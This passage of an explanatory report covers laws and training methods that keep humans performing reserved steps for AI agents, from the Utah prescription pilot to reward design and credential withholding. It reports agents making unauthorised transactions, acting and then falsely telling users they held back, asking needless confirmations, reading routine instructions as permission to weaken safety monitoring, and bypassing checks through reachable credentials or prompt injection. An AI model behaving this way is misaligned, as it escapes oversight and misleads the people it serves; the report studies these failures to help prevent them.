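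Requiring a physician to make the decision doesn't ensure that she thinks about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denied claims. Cigna disputed the account, but a doctor working at anything like that speed is only signing the computer's decision.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, requires therapists to perform some steps themselves, approve others, and take responsibility for the work they give to AI. Therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use AI to produce a treatment plan only if they review and approve it. When they use AI for permitted work, such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, they remain fully responsible for what it produces. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per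 violation.

Suppose a therapist's agent reminds a client about her Tuesday appointment, and she replies that she can't face it. The agent may offer her Thursday instead. If it tries to comfort her, the therapist has broken the law, because the Act counts reassurance in response to distress as therapeutic communication. The agent has to pass the message to the therapist, even if it would have comforted the client better than the therapist does.

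The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy, so the same client might lawfully get the same comforting words from a self-help app. The exemption is hard to justify if the worry is that AI gives bad comfort, but easier to justify if the state mainly wants anyone who pays for therapy to get a qualified therapist.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A human reconsiders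 the automated decision only if she asks.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score by computer is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a woman's score this way, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's, which would have left an obvious way around Article 22.

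The judgment creates a problem for companies that hope to comply by leaving the last click to an employee. A loan officer who presses "refuse" whenever the score is low performs the step, but the computer has already determined the result. The case involved a separate scoring company, and a court might analyse a bank's own software differently. Even so, a bank would be taking a risk if it assumed that her click makes the decision a human one.

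### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to perform any step or, in most cases, to approve one, although the Act is often said to require a "human in the loop".

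Article 14 does reserve one decision for people, which is whether a system has correctly identified someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

None of this applies yet. Under the original Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

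### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah is testing an exception. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot made by the company Doctronic. The chatbot looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, asks about the patient's medical history, and either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

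The terms, which the state and the company signed in October 2025, appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They let the AI itself authorise a renewal. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how physicians are to withdraw in three phases:

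| Phase | What a physician does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval |
| Two | Reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them | Agent acts, person monitors |
| Three | Reviews a random sample | Agent acts, person monitors some cases |

The physician has to write a renewal herself only if the chatbot passes the patient to her. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, saying the company checks only 10% of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines.

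In April, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

The board's worry is a good reason to examine patients regularly, but a weaker reason to have a physician authorise each renewal. Doctronic points out in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. A physician who does that will miss a new stomach ulcer just as the chatbot might. The pilot requires patients to see a clinician periodically, in person or by video, which addresses the worry more directly.

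In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They considered it overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, so they weren't accepting whatever it proposed. But the reviewers were the company's own physicians, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many bad renewals they would have caught. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities when they tried to attack the system, although the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

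Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives more recent figures from data that journalists obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. Two physicians both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals under review. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

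The pilot was still in phase one in the summer, when Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, which suggests that the state extended the pilot.

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. Under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to take action against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, as long as she doesn't deal with the patient directly. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state AI office's claims that the name proves an accountable practitioner stands behind the renewal and that licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched".

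Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has to insure itself against their claims. But its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article relayed by Nonalgorithmic. In the article, Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that responsibility is now spread over the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. When an ordinary doctor wrongly renews a prescription, one named clinician is responsible and could lose their licence.

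### Who pays when a shopping agent gets it wrong

If a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, its user generally bears the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using the agent to lending someone a credit card. The bank treats the purchase as authorised because the user gave the agent permission to buy, even if she didn't want that particular item.

The article relies heavily on one source, the chief executive of an identity-verification company, but US credit card law supports the same point. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, and a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Congress wrote those words about people, and courts have not fully settled how they apply to software.

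An agent that orders shoes in the wrong size has acted within its authority, so the user pays unless the shop takes them back. If a thief breaks into her account and buys the shoes, she can dispute the charge. An agent that spends $500 after she told it to stop at $50 is harder to classify, because neither the shop nor the bank could see the limit. A prompt injection is even harder to classify, because the user authorised the agent but an attacker chose the purchase.

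Kiplinger advises giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss whatever the law turns out to be. It also names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases.

The user would bear the loss for the wrong shoes even if she pressed "buy" herself. Pressing it would remove any doubt about whether she authorised the purchase, which mostly helps the bank. It might even leave her worse off with American Express, if the company protects only purchases that the agent completes. She may still want to make the payment to reduce the risk of error, since she is more likely to notice the mistake, but this wouldn't change who bears the loss.

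### The argument that someone must act in order to answer

Paying for a mistake isn't all that people mean by accountability. A patient who becomes ill after a wrong renewal may also want someone to explain what happened and to accept blame if it is due. This suggests an argument for having people perform steps that could do serious harm:

1. Someone must answer for a step that does serious harm.
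2. It is fair to make a person answer only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it.
3. Performing the step gives her that knowledge and control.
4. A person should therefore perform the step.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because a person might also have enough knowledge and control by approving a step or setting strict limits for the agent.

The third premise is also often false. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

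One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, and stalled it. All 228 people on board died, and much of the blame fell on the crew. The pilots made serious mistakes, but performing the step themselves, with their hands on the controls, didn't give them the knowledge they needed.

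A bookkeeper can end up in the same position. Suppose the agent matches a forged invoice to a real order and fills in the payment form, and she presses the button to send it, her thirtieth payment that afternoon. The bank's records show that she paid. Her employer can blame her for not checking, and the agent's vendor can point out that its product never sends money. She takes the blame because the agent handed the step back to her, yet she knows hardly more about the payment than she would have from an approval prompt.

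Utah's named prescriber is even less involved in the step. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Perrone that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. A doctor in that position couldn't know much about each renewal issued under her name. The state's promise protects her licence, but she could still be sued over a patient she never met.

The accountability argument is stronger if the agent hands back more than the click. It is much fairer to ask the bookkeeper why she paid if she had the original documents, time to phone the printer and the authority to refuse without getting into trouble. But most of her knowledge then comes from the checking, which she could also do if she only approved the payment.

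### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, also ties responsibility to control but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither could have foreseen. If it then does harm, Matthias argues, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, although people will still feel that someone should be blamed.

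Having a person perform the last step can close this responsibility gap, since her own actions aren't the output of a learning machine, but only if she makes a real choice. If she relies on an unpredictable agent to tell her whom to pay, there is still nobody who deserves the blame for the agent's preparation, and her click makes that harder to see. An uninformed person at the end of the process gets blamed anyway, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

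In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions as a way to close the gap without having a person perform each step. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise her own moral responsibility for its effects.

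An invoice agent would meet the tracking condition if it paid the printer because the work was done and the order matched, and would have withheld payment if either had been false. It would meet the tracing condition if, for example, the firm's finance director had tested the agent, knew how it tended to fail and accepted responsibility for its payments. She could then answer for a wrong payment without having touched the form. The bookkeeper who presses the button on a forged invoice meets neither condition, even though no one else acted.

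Tracing is demanding for agents built on large language models. Even the companies that make these agents can't always explain why they act as they do, so a finance director may understand her agent much less than she thinks. She needs to understand less if the agent can do less, for example if it can only pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount. She has a stronger reason to leave decisions beyond those limits to a person who can explain them.

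### Making the deployer pay regardless

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if she took reasonable care. It conflicts with the second premise, at least where money is concerned, because the firm that deploys an agent would owe compensation even if no one showed that a person knew or controlled anything. Similarly, an employer can already owe compensation when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

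This is simpler for the victim than arguing over who pressed the button. It also gives the firm a reason to use whichever arrangement causes the least harm, whereas a law requiring the bookkeeper to press the button would apply even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

Strict liability also has weaknesses. A small firm may be unable to pay, and it usually can't repair a fault in a model that another company trained. Holding the developer liable as well would help, but wouldn't cover every loss. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for injury, property damage and data loss caused by defective software, but not for money sent to the wrong account. A firm can also shift the consequences to others through its terms of service or by disciplining the employee who clicked.

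Compensation doesn't give the victim an explanation or stop a careless person from doing the same thing again. A firm can meet both needs by naming a manager who chose the agent, can switch it off and has to account for its mistakes. The manager will need good records of what the agent did and who authorised it, but she doesn't need to carry out its steps.

The patent attorney's signature is different because it certifies what she herself knows and believes. Her firm could promise to pay for every error in the filing, and her agent could be more accurate than she is, but neither would make it true that she had read the sixty documents. The same applies to a witness's oath or a director's declaration that she has reviewed the accounts. Legislators could choose to accept an agent's report instead, but as long as they require the person's own statement, she has to do what it describes and then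 make the statement herself.

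## Training an agent to hand steps back

An agent that prepares a patent filing perfectly still breaks the rules if it types the attorney's signature. Training for accuracy can't prevent this, because the name is correct. Its developer has to train it separately to hand that step back to the attorney, using a written policy, examples and rewards.

### From a policy to training examples

Someone first has to write down which steps the agent must not perform itself. OpenAI's tiers are one such policy. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter one for a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. The model must stop at "critical points", which are binding transactions or agreements that need the user's permission. These include using personal data to complete a purchase, writing to someone on the user's behalf, and doing anything difficult to reverse. An agent that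 books flights, for example, should find the flight and stop before checkout.

The next step is to collect examples in which the agent stops in the right place. Awadallah and colleagues had two AI agents work through web tasks together. One operated the browser, and the other, the orchestrator, looked at the screen after every action and noted whether the next one would cross a critical point. If so, the browser agent had to stop, even if it would otherwise have continued. The researchers disabled every action except stopping, rather than just cutting the recording there, so that the browser agent would work out for itself why it couldn't go on. They included its explanation in the example, which they argue helps the trained model recognise critical points it hasn't met before.

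Awadallah and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on 145,603 recorded runs that contained about a million steps in total. At each step, the model learned to predict the next thought and action from what had happened so far. At a critical point, the correct action was to end the run and give control back to the user.

The recordings didn't continue past the critical points, and the researchers warn that the model may behave unexpectedly there. An invoice agent trained this way would leave the payment to the bookkeeper, but it wouldn't have learned to resume afterwards and file the record.

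Its successor crosses critical points itself once the user agrees, instead of handing those steps back. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Fara-1.5* that users in internal studies found this smoother and felt more in control. The change required recordings of agents sending emails and completing bookings, actions that would have had real consequences on live websites. The team therefore built six imitation sites, including an email service and a marketplace, and compared each site's database before and after a run to see what the agent had changed.

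For each task, a language model judges whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, whether she has given all the details of the task, and whether she has given the personal information it needs. These three yes-or-no answers sort tasks into eight kinds. In the four where she has authorised the action, the agent obtains anything missing and submits, while in the other four it asks before submitting. An automatic checker discards any run that crosses a critical point without approval.

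These examples teach the agent that a sentence such as "You have my permission to submit the purchase" allows it to take the action. That is wrong for a reserved step, where the agent should prepare what it can and then stop in all eight cases, whatever the user has permitted.

Examples also cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, tried to widen the range automatically for phone agents, which they say developers usually train to finish tasks regardless of safety. Starting from one demonstrated task, their program generates new ones, runs them on a simulated Android phone, and is rewarded for finding new tasks and sensitive screens. It produced about 160 tasks in its first round before new ones became rare, then 100 and 70 in the next two. Nayak and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the program was covering the possibilities.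 It could also mean that the program was failing to generate tasks that were still possible, in which case any sensitive screen it had not found would still be missing from the training data.

### Letting the agent practise

Fine-tuning trains an agent to imitate recordings of good runs. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, so it can also learn from mistakes that aren't in the recordings. OpenAI used both methods for Operator. Supervised examples taught it to read the screen and click accurately, and reinforcement learning improved its reasoning and its ability to correct errors. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites AskBench, a project that uses reinforcement learning to train models to decide whether to ask the user a question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's training penalised unauthorised actions across many kinds of task.

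To learn to hand steps back, an agent needs an action for doing so, alongside clicking and typing. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, includes one called ASK_ACTION. The agent explains why it is asking and exactly what help it needs, a human expert performs the step, and the agent continues. It uses the action when it is unsure or lacks information, whether or not the step is reserved for a human.

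No firm could staff a million practice runs with experts, but the same action would work in training if a simulated person took the expert's place. The run should continue after the person's step so that the invoice agent could learn to check that the payment went through, and to respond if the bookkeeper changed the amount or decided not to pay.

### How often agents stop when they should

OpenAI has published recall figures for its agents since January 2025. The 92% it reported for Operator was an average over 20 categories of risky action, so recall in some categories could have been much lower. The table adds later figures from OpenAI (2025) on the o3 version of Operator, and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which also covers earlier models.

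| Agent or model | All confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| o3 Operator | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The overall figure barely moved in eighteen months, although the agents became far more capable. Small differences between rows mean little. When OpenAI reported on ChatGPT agent, it also restated the two Operator scores as 90.8% and 92.1%, and said flaws in the test made the 91% an underestimate. Perhaps no agent can score much above 94% on this test. But if the figures are right and an agent's misses are independent, an agent with 93% recall will stop at all three such steps in a three-step task only about 80% of the time.

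For GPT-6 Astra, its newest model in these reports, OpenAI instead counted unwanted outcomes when models worked in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
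| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy is a set of written instructions about when the model must get the user's approval. Sol depended heavily on it, while Astra had learned most of the restraint in training. Even with the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of these deliberately difficult tests, although it had asked for confirmation in 98% of the financial transactions in the other test. A high recall score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on confusing ones.

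OpenAI trains its models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can write, so the rules can change without retraining. A firm could add a rule that the agent must never press "pay", but the rule would last only until somebody edited the instructions.

All these figures concern approvals. An agent that asks "Shall I send it?" and then sends it scores perfectly, even if a person was supposed to do the sending. Awadallah and colleagues came closer to measuring hand-backs with a 23-task test of whether Fara-7B stops at critical points, but even a perfect score on 23 tasks wouldn't rule out a true miss rate of about one stop in eight. Their later benchmark gives credit for correct work up to a critical point, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Fara1.5 earned that credit on 64.5% of tasks. That score depends on how well the agent uses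 websites as well as whether it stops, so it isn't a recall figure either.

### Handing over when the person would do better

Researchers have a well-developed theory of when a machine should pass a case to a human, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) call learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. In earlier methods, a model passed on any case where its confidence fell below a fixed level. Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores the abilities of the person who receives the case. That person may be no better than the model on cases where its confidence is low, and much better on some where its confidence is high.

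Let $\ell_A(x)$ be the loss to expect if the agent handles case $x$, $\ell_H(x)$ the loss to expect if the person does, and $c$ the cost of involving her. The agent should hand over when

$$\ell_A(x) > \ell_H(x) + c$$

This applies the earlier comparison of error rates to each case separately. Suppose the bookkeeper's time costs £5 and a wrong payment loses the full £1,840. The error rates below are invented.

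| Invoice | Agent's error rate | Bookkeeper's error rate | Agent's expected loss | Bookkeeper's expected loss plus £5 | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, from a regular supplier | 0.1% | 0.5% | £1.84 | £14.20 | Agent |
| Blurred scan | 6% | 1% | £110.40 | £23.40 | Bookkeeper |
| Excellent forgery | 60% | 60% | £1,104 | £1,109 | Agent |

The last row looks absurd, but the bookkeeper would lose just as much money, and the rule can't choose to phone the supplier instead.

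Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model to choose when to defer to an expert. They added "defer" to a classifier's possible answers and designed a training penalty that leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In the simplest version, where all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the model defers whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer.

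The method needs records of how well the person handled similar cases. A firm may have years of invoices that its bookkeeper paid herself, but they won't show how well she does once the agent passes her only the blurred scans and odd requests.

### Two robots that ask for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) developed *ThriftyDAgger* for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot asks the person to take over when its situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel when several versions of the robot's control software, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree too much about the next movement. It counts as risky when the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task from its current position is low. The designer decides how often the robot may interrupt, and the method adjusts its thresholds to match.

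In a study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people each supervised three robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. ThriftyDAgger does hand steps back to a human, because the person steers the robot until it can continue.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. When told to put "the bowl" in the microwave with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot lists its possible actions and gives each a probability. It then needs a cut-off for deciding which actions to consider.

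KnowNo sets the cut-off using conformal prediction. The researchers first run the model on situations for which they know the right action. To succeed 85% of the time, they choose a cut-off that the right action's score exceeds in slightly more than 85% of those situations. The robot later keeps every action that scores above the cut-off. If only one remains, it takes that action, and otherwise it asks. With a cut-off of 0.2, it would ask about the bowls if it gave plastic 0.55 and metal 0.35, but not if it gave plastic 0.92.

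The guarantee holds on average across situations like those in the first set, so it doesn't cover any particular bowl or an unfamiliar kitchen. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The person usually only supplies missing information by saying which action is right, and the robot carries it out. The bookkeeper also supplies missing information when she tells the agent which purchase order applies.

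### Why confidence does not find reserved steps

Suppose the invoice agent has filled in the payment form correctly and is 97% sure that the next action is to press "pay". Under KnowNo, the agent would press the button, because no other action clears the cut-off. ThriftyDAgger would also leave the step to the agent, because the thousandth payment isn't novel and the estimated risk of failure is low. Learning to defer compares £1.84 with £14.20 and gives the same result. These results are sensible if the step should go to whoever is more likely to succeed, but a reserved step should go to the human regardless.

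*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and has a second learning agent decide when to interrupt a robot, what correction to make and when to return control. A human can still take over, but only as a safety backstop.

To include reserved steps, the rule needs a second condition. Let $R(s)$ be 1 if the policy reserves step $s$ and 0 otherwise. The agent should hand back when

$$R(s)=1 \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_A > \ell_H + c$$

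The value of $R(s)$ comes from the policy. Data collection for Fara-7B worked similarly, since the orchestrator's judgement that a critical point was next took priority over its judgement about whether the task was finished.

A developer could also use the loss function to reserve a step for a human. If an agent types the attorney's signature, the filing is invalid however accurate the typing, so the agent's expected loss for signing is the loss assigned to an invalid filing. An agent trained with learning to defer would then hand the signature back every time. But this works only because the developer has already decided that the agent's signature counts as a failure.

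Confidence still matters for recognising a reserved step. An unfamiliar website may label its payment button "continue", so the agent can know how to press the button but be unsure whether pressing it will move money.

### Rewarding a well-prepared hand-back

Rewarding an agent only for finished tasks encourages it to continue past steps reserved for a human. Awadallah and colleagues found this problem in their own benchmark. The original scoring penalized an agent for stopping at a page that asked for customer details, even if it could finish the purchase only by making them up. Training on those scores would have taught an agent to invent a name and address. The revised version counts stopping at that page as success.

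Rewarding every stop trains an agent to stop too often, because an agent that stops before each click catches every step it should hand back, a recall of 100%. OpenAI tests its models for requesting unnecessary confirmations. It observed this fault in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classes it as deceptive. OpenAI also tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to ask questions and may stop when its user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

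A better reward gives credit for the preparation as well as the stop. In the invoice task, four phases come before the payment. Suppose the agent earns:

- 1 point for each of the four phases it completes correctly,
- 3 points for stopping just before the payment with a correct form and the invoice and order attached,
- −1 point for each stop at a step that isn't reserved, and
- −10 points for making the payment itself.

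The table compares this with two simpler rewards, one point per completed task and one point per stop.

| What the agent does | Completed tasks | Stops | Prepared hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares everything and pays | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Gives the whole job back at the start | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Enters and confirms the wrong account, then stops before paying | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prepares everything but also stops before each of the four phases | 0 | 5 | 3 |
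| Prepares everything and stops once, before paying | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only the last reward makes the last behaviour the best one. The first favours paying, and the second favours five interruptions.

The size of the penalty decides how cautious the agent becomes when it can't tell whether a step is reserved. If it thinks the probability is $r$, stopping earns $3r-(1-r)$ on average and carrying on earns $-10r$. Stopping is better when

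$$4r-1>-10r,\quad\text{or}\quad r>\tfrac{1}{14}\approx 7\%$$

With a penalty of 100 points, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the agent will stop at almost any button it doesn't recognise. A developer can reduce needless stops without causing more missed hand-backs only by making the reserved steps easier to recognise, through clearer policies and more varied examples.

The credit for stopping also matters because graders miss some wrongful payments. Suppose a grader catches a share $q$ of the payments the agent wrongly makes and mistakes the rest for finished tasks worth 5 points. Paying then earns $5(1-q)-10q$ on average. If a hand-back earns nothing, the grader must catch more than a third of these payments before stopping scores better. If a hand-back earns 3 points, the grader needs to catch only about 13%.

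An agent may learn to collect the 3 points without helping anyone, for example by attaching forty pages that the bookkeeper won't read. The grader could instead have a simulated bookkeeper perform the step using only what the agent gave her, and reward the agent if she pays the right bills and refuses the wrong ones. Some of these tests could include a false invoice among the documents. But a simulated bookkeeper can read forty pages in seconds, so the developer would still need to test the hand-backs on real people who have other work to do.

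### Whether agents know when not to act

An agent that is good at completing tasks isn't necessarily good at recognizing when to hold back. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair contained a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or unusually high stakes. To get a pair right, the agent had to decline that task or ask about it, and complete the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% of pairs right.

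The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The tests date from May 2026 or earlier, so they don't include Astra, but newer models had not improved consistently. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

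The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only required a report. They did best when they lacked a tool the task required, getting 67% of pairs right, and worst when evidence conflicted, getting 28% right. Agents are evidently better at detecting when they can't do something than when they shouldn't.

In tasks where the reason to stop appeared partway through, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back. If the reward were based on the agent's final message, those runs would count as successes, so the grader has to check what the agent did.

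Liu and colleagues counted a refusal or a question as success, so an agent could score 100% without ever preparing a step for somebody else to finish. But an agent that hands steps back also needs to refuse or ask before acting, because once it has cancelled a flight, it can no longer leave that step to a person.

Agents can also read permission into instructions that don't grant it. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in its coding agents to eagerness to finish and overly permissive readings of instructions. In October 2026, it described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Training examples for reserved steps should therefore include everyday phrases such as "get this paid today", where the right response is to stop.

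### Rules that weaken between agents

Large tasks often pass through several agents, and the one that reaches a step reserved for a human may know the rule only from another agent's notes. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a firm restriction when agents pass it on this way. One agent reviewed an office request and correctly found that something, such as a missing security approval, forbade the action. A second agent wrote a note for a third, which chose what to do without seeing the full policy. The researchers varied how the second agent wrote the note.

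When the note kept the restriction in full, the third agent never took the forbidden action. In other notes the restriction still appeared, but as a formality or a point to check later. The table gives some of the results from 1,296 runs.

| How the note treated the restriction | Restriction lost its force | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the unresolved approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
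| Passed through several rounds of summary | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |

The tasks were artificial, and the third agent had instructions to obey explicit restrictions but not mere caveats, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in real offices. They do show how a summary can drop a restriction while still mentioning its subject. The loss is hard to spot because someone who searched the notes for "approval" would still find the word.

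Restoring the full restriction to a set of weakened notes cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only an explicit instruction to stop had the same effect, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. Telling the next agent that the bookkeeper hasn't paid yet is much less useful than telling it to stop.

Sun and colleagues also left the weakened notes unchanged and told the third agent to check its authorisation before acting. This cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the notes remained as misleading to later agents. A note about the printer's invoice should therefore say that the agent must stop before the payment, which only the bookkeeper may make, and leave the form unsent until she makes it. It should add that nobody's approval lifts the restriction, because the next agent may otherwise seek approval.

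## Enforcing a reservation and auditing it

A note telling the next agent to leave the payment to the bookkeeper works only if that agent obeys it. The firm can rely on the note, have other software check each action before it runs, or withhold whatever the agent would need to make the payment. These safeguards differ most when the agent makes a mistake.

### Instructions, checks and withheld credentials

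An instruction gives no protection if the model misreads the situation. If the agent mistakes a payment button labelled "continue" for a link to the next page, it will press the button and still appear to be following its instructions. OpenAI tells developers that instructions to a model complement permission checks in the surrounding software but don't replace them.

A check runs outside the model, in the software that controls the browser. When the agent asks to click a button, the software decides whether to click it, ask for approval or hand control to the user. If the agent tries to make a payment it should have handed back, the check prevents harm as long as it recognises the click as a payment. Recognising such actions is harder when the agent sends several at once or writes a script. OpenAI advises developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. It also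 advises them to enforce permissions inside the functions that a script calls, because one script can perform many actions.

The check shouldn't depend on a model that reads the same documents as the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that hostile content could lead such a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk, and recommends fixed rules instead. The guidance also describes "return of control", a feature that passes the agent's proposed action to the firm's own application instead of running it. The application could show the bookkeeper the prepared payment and leave her to make it at the bank. AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action, if nobody responds in time.

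If the agent lacks the credential for the payment, the bank will reject a payment it attempts by mistake. But it is hard to make sure that the agent lacks the credential. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass a check. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token within its reach. An auditor therefore has to look for saved passwords, access tokens in files, and browsers that are still signed in.

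Withholding a credential can also block steps the agent should perform. The invoice agent has to fill in the bank's form, so it needs a login that can prepare a payment but not release it. If the bank doesn't offer one, the agent can write the payment details to a file for the bookkeeper to upload.

| Safeguard | If the agent tries to pay by mistake | What could still let the payment through |
|---|---|---|
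| Instruction | The payment goes out | Any misreading by the model |
| Software check | The software blocks it if it recognises the payment | An unfamiliar button, a script or a route around the check |
| Withheld credential | The bank refuses it | Another credential within reach, or a bookkeeper who types her security code into the agent's chat |

### Signals that an agent cannot produce

When an agent and a person share a browser, the bank can't tell their clicks apart, so it needs a signal that only the person can give.

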